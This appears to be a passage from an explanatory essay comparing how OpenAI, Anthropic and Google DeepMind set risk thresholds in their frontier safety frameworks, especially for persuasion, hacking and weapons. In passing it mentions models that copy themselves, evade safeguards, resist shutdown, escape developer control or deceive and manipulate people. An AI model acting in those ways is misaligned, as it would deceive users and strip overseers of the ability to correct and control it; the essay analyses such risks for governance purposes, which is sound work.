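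Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised OpenAI's new framework for its clearer categories and its emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. Mowshowitz criticised the company in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that again covers harmful manipulation. This Frontier Governance Framework is meant to show how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. The European rules are the likelier reason for including manipulation. Chin reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks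 and serious crimes, and escape from the developer's control, but not persuasion as such. OpenAI still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote, but said the company did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. At that time, Anthropic also had hacking under "ongoing assessment", without a fixed threshold.

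Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to follow the threat more closely, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The July version has no separate row for hacking or persuasion. Deception and manipulation appear under the threshold for misaligned AI, which also requires extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue goals autonomously.

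Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March, researchers randomly assigned people to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. They then measured changes in attitudes and behaviour.

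Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. The company argues against costly security measures for models that reach it because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The April update also added lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell how close Google's thresholds are to ten million deaths.

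### What a separate threshold implies

A company that gives a skill its own threshold thinks that the skill could be the missing part of a disaster. These thresholds mostly support the assisted reading. OpenAI's lower threshold for biology covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's covers help for people with low to medium resources. Both are based on what the AI adds when someone else supplies the motive and carries out the attack.

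The thresholds do not imply that one skill would be enough by itself. OpenAI lists a "lack of autonomous capability" as one possible reason to believe that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This would be strange if hacking or biological knowledge were enough without autonomy. Google defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm, but it also expects to assess abilities such as agency, tool use and reasoning.

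Some thresholds also group several skills under one name. OpenAI's highest level for hacking covers planning an attack as well as breaking in. One way to reach the highest level for biology is to complete the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent, using laboratory equipment, without human intervention. These levels come closer to describing one skill that would be enough on its own, but only because they count planning and laboratory work as part of the skill.

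Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that a disaster will follow, because companies use the thresholds to decide when to add protections rather than to predict deaths. OpenAI has since put its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the "Critical" category for hacking, and no attack that killed thousands of people has followed so far, but the models are too new for this to be strong evidence of safety.

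GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The agreement between companies and lawmakers about weapons and hacking is therefore weaker evidence than if each had chosen these categories independently.

Google and Anthropic both describe a version of the bootstrapping reading in which the final danger comes from the abilities that AI research produces. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach its AI-research thresholds than for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking or manipulation, because a thief could use such a model to develop more powerful ones. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

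The lack of a threshold for a skill is only weak evidence that the skill is safe. A slow change in what people believe could fail OpenAI's tests of measurability and immediacy even if it eventually had serious effects. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A permanent loss of human control, which is one of the worst outcomes anyone has proposed for persuasion, might not qualify if it caused none of these.
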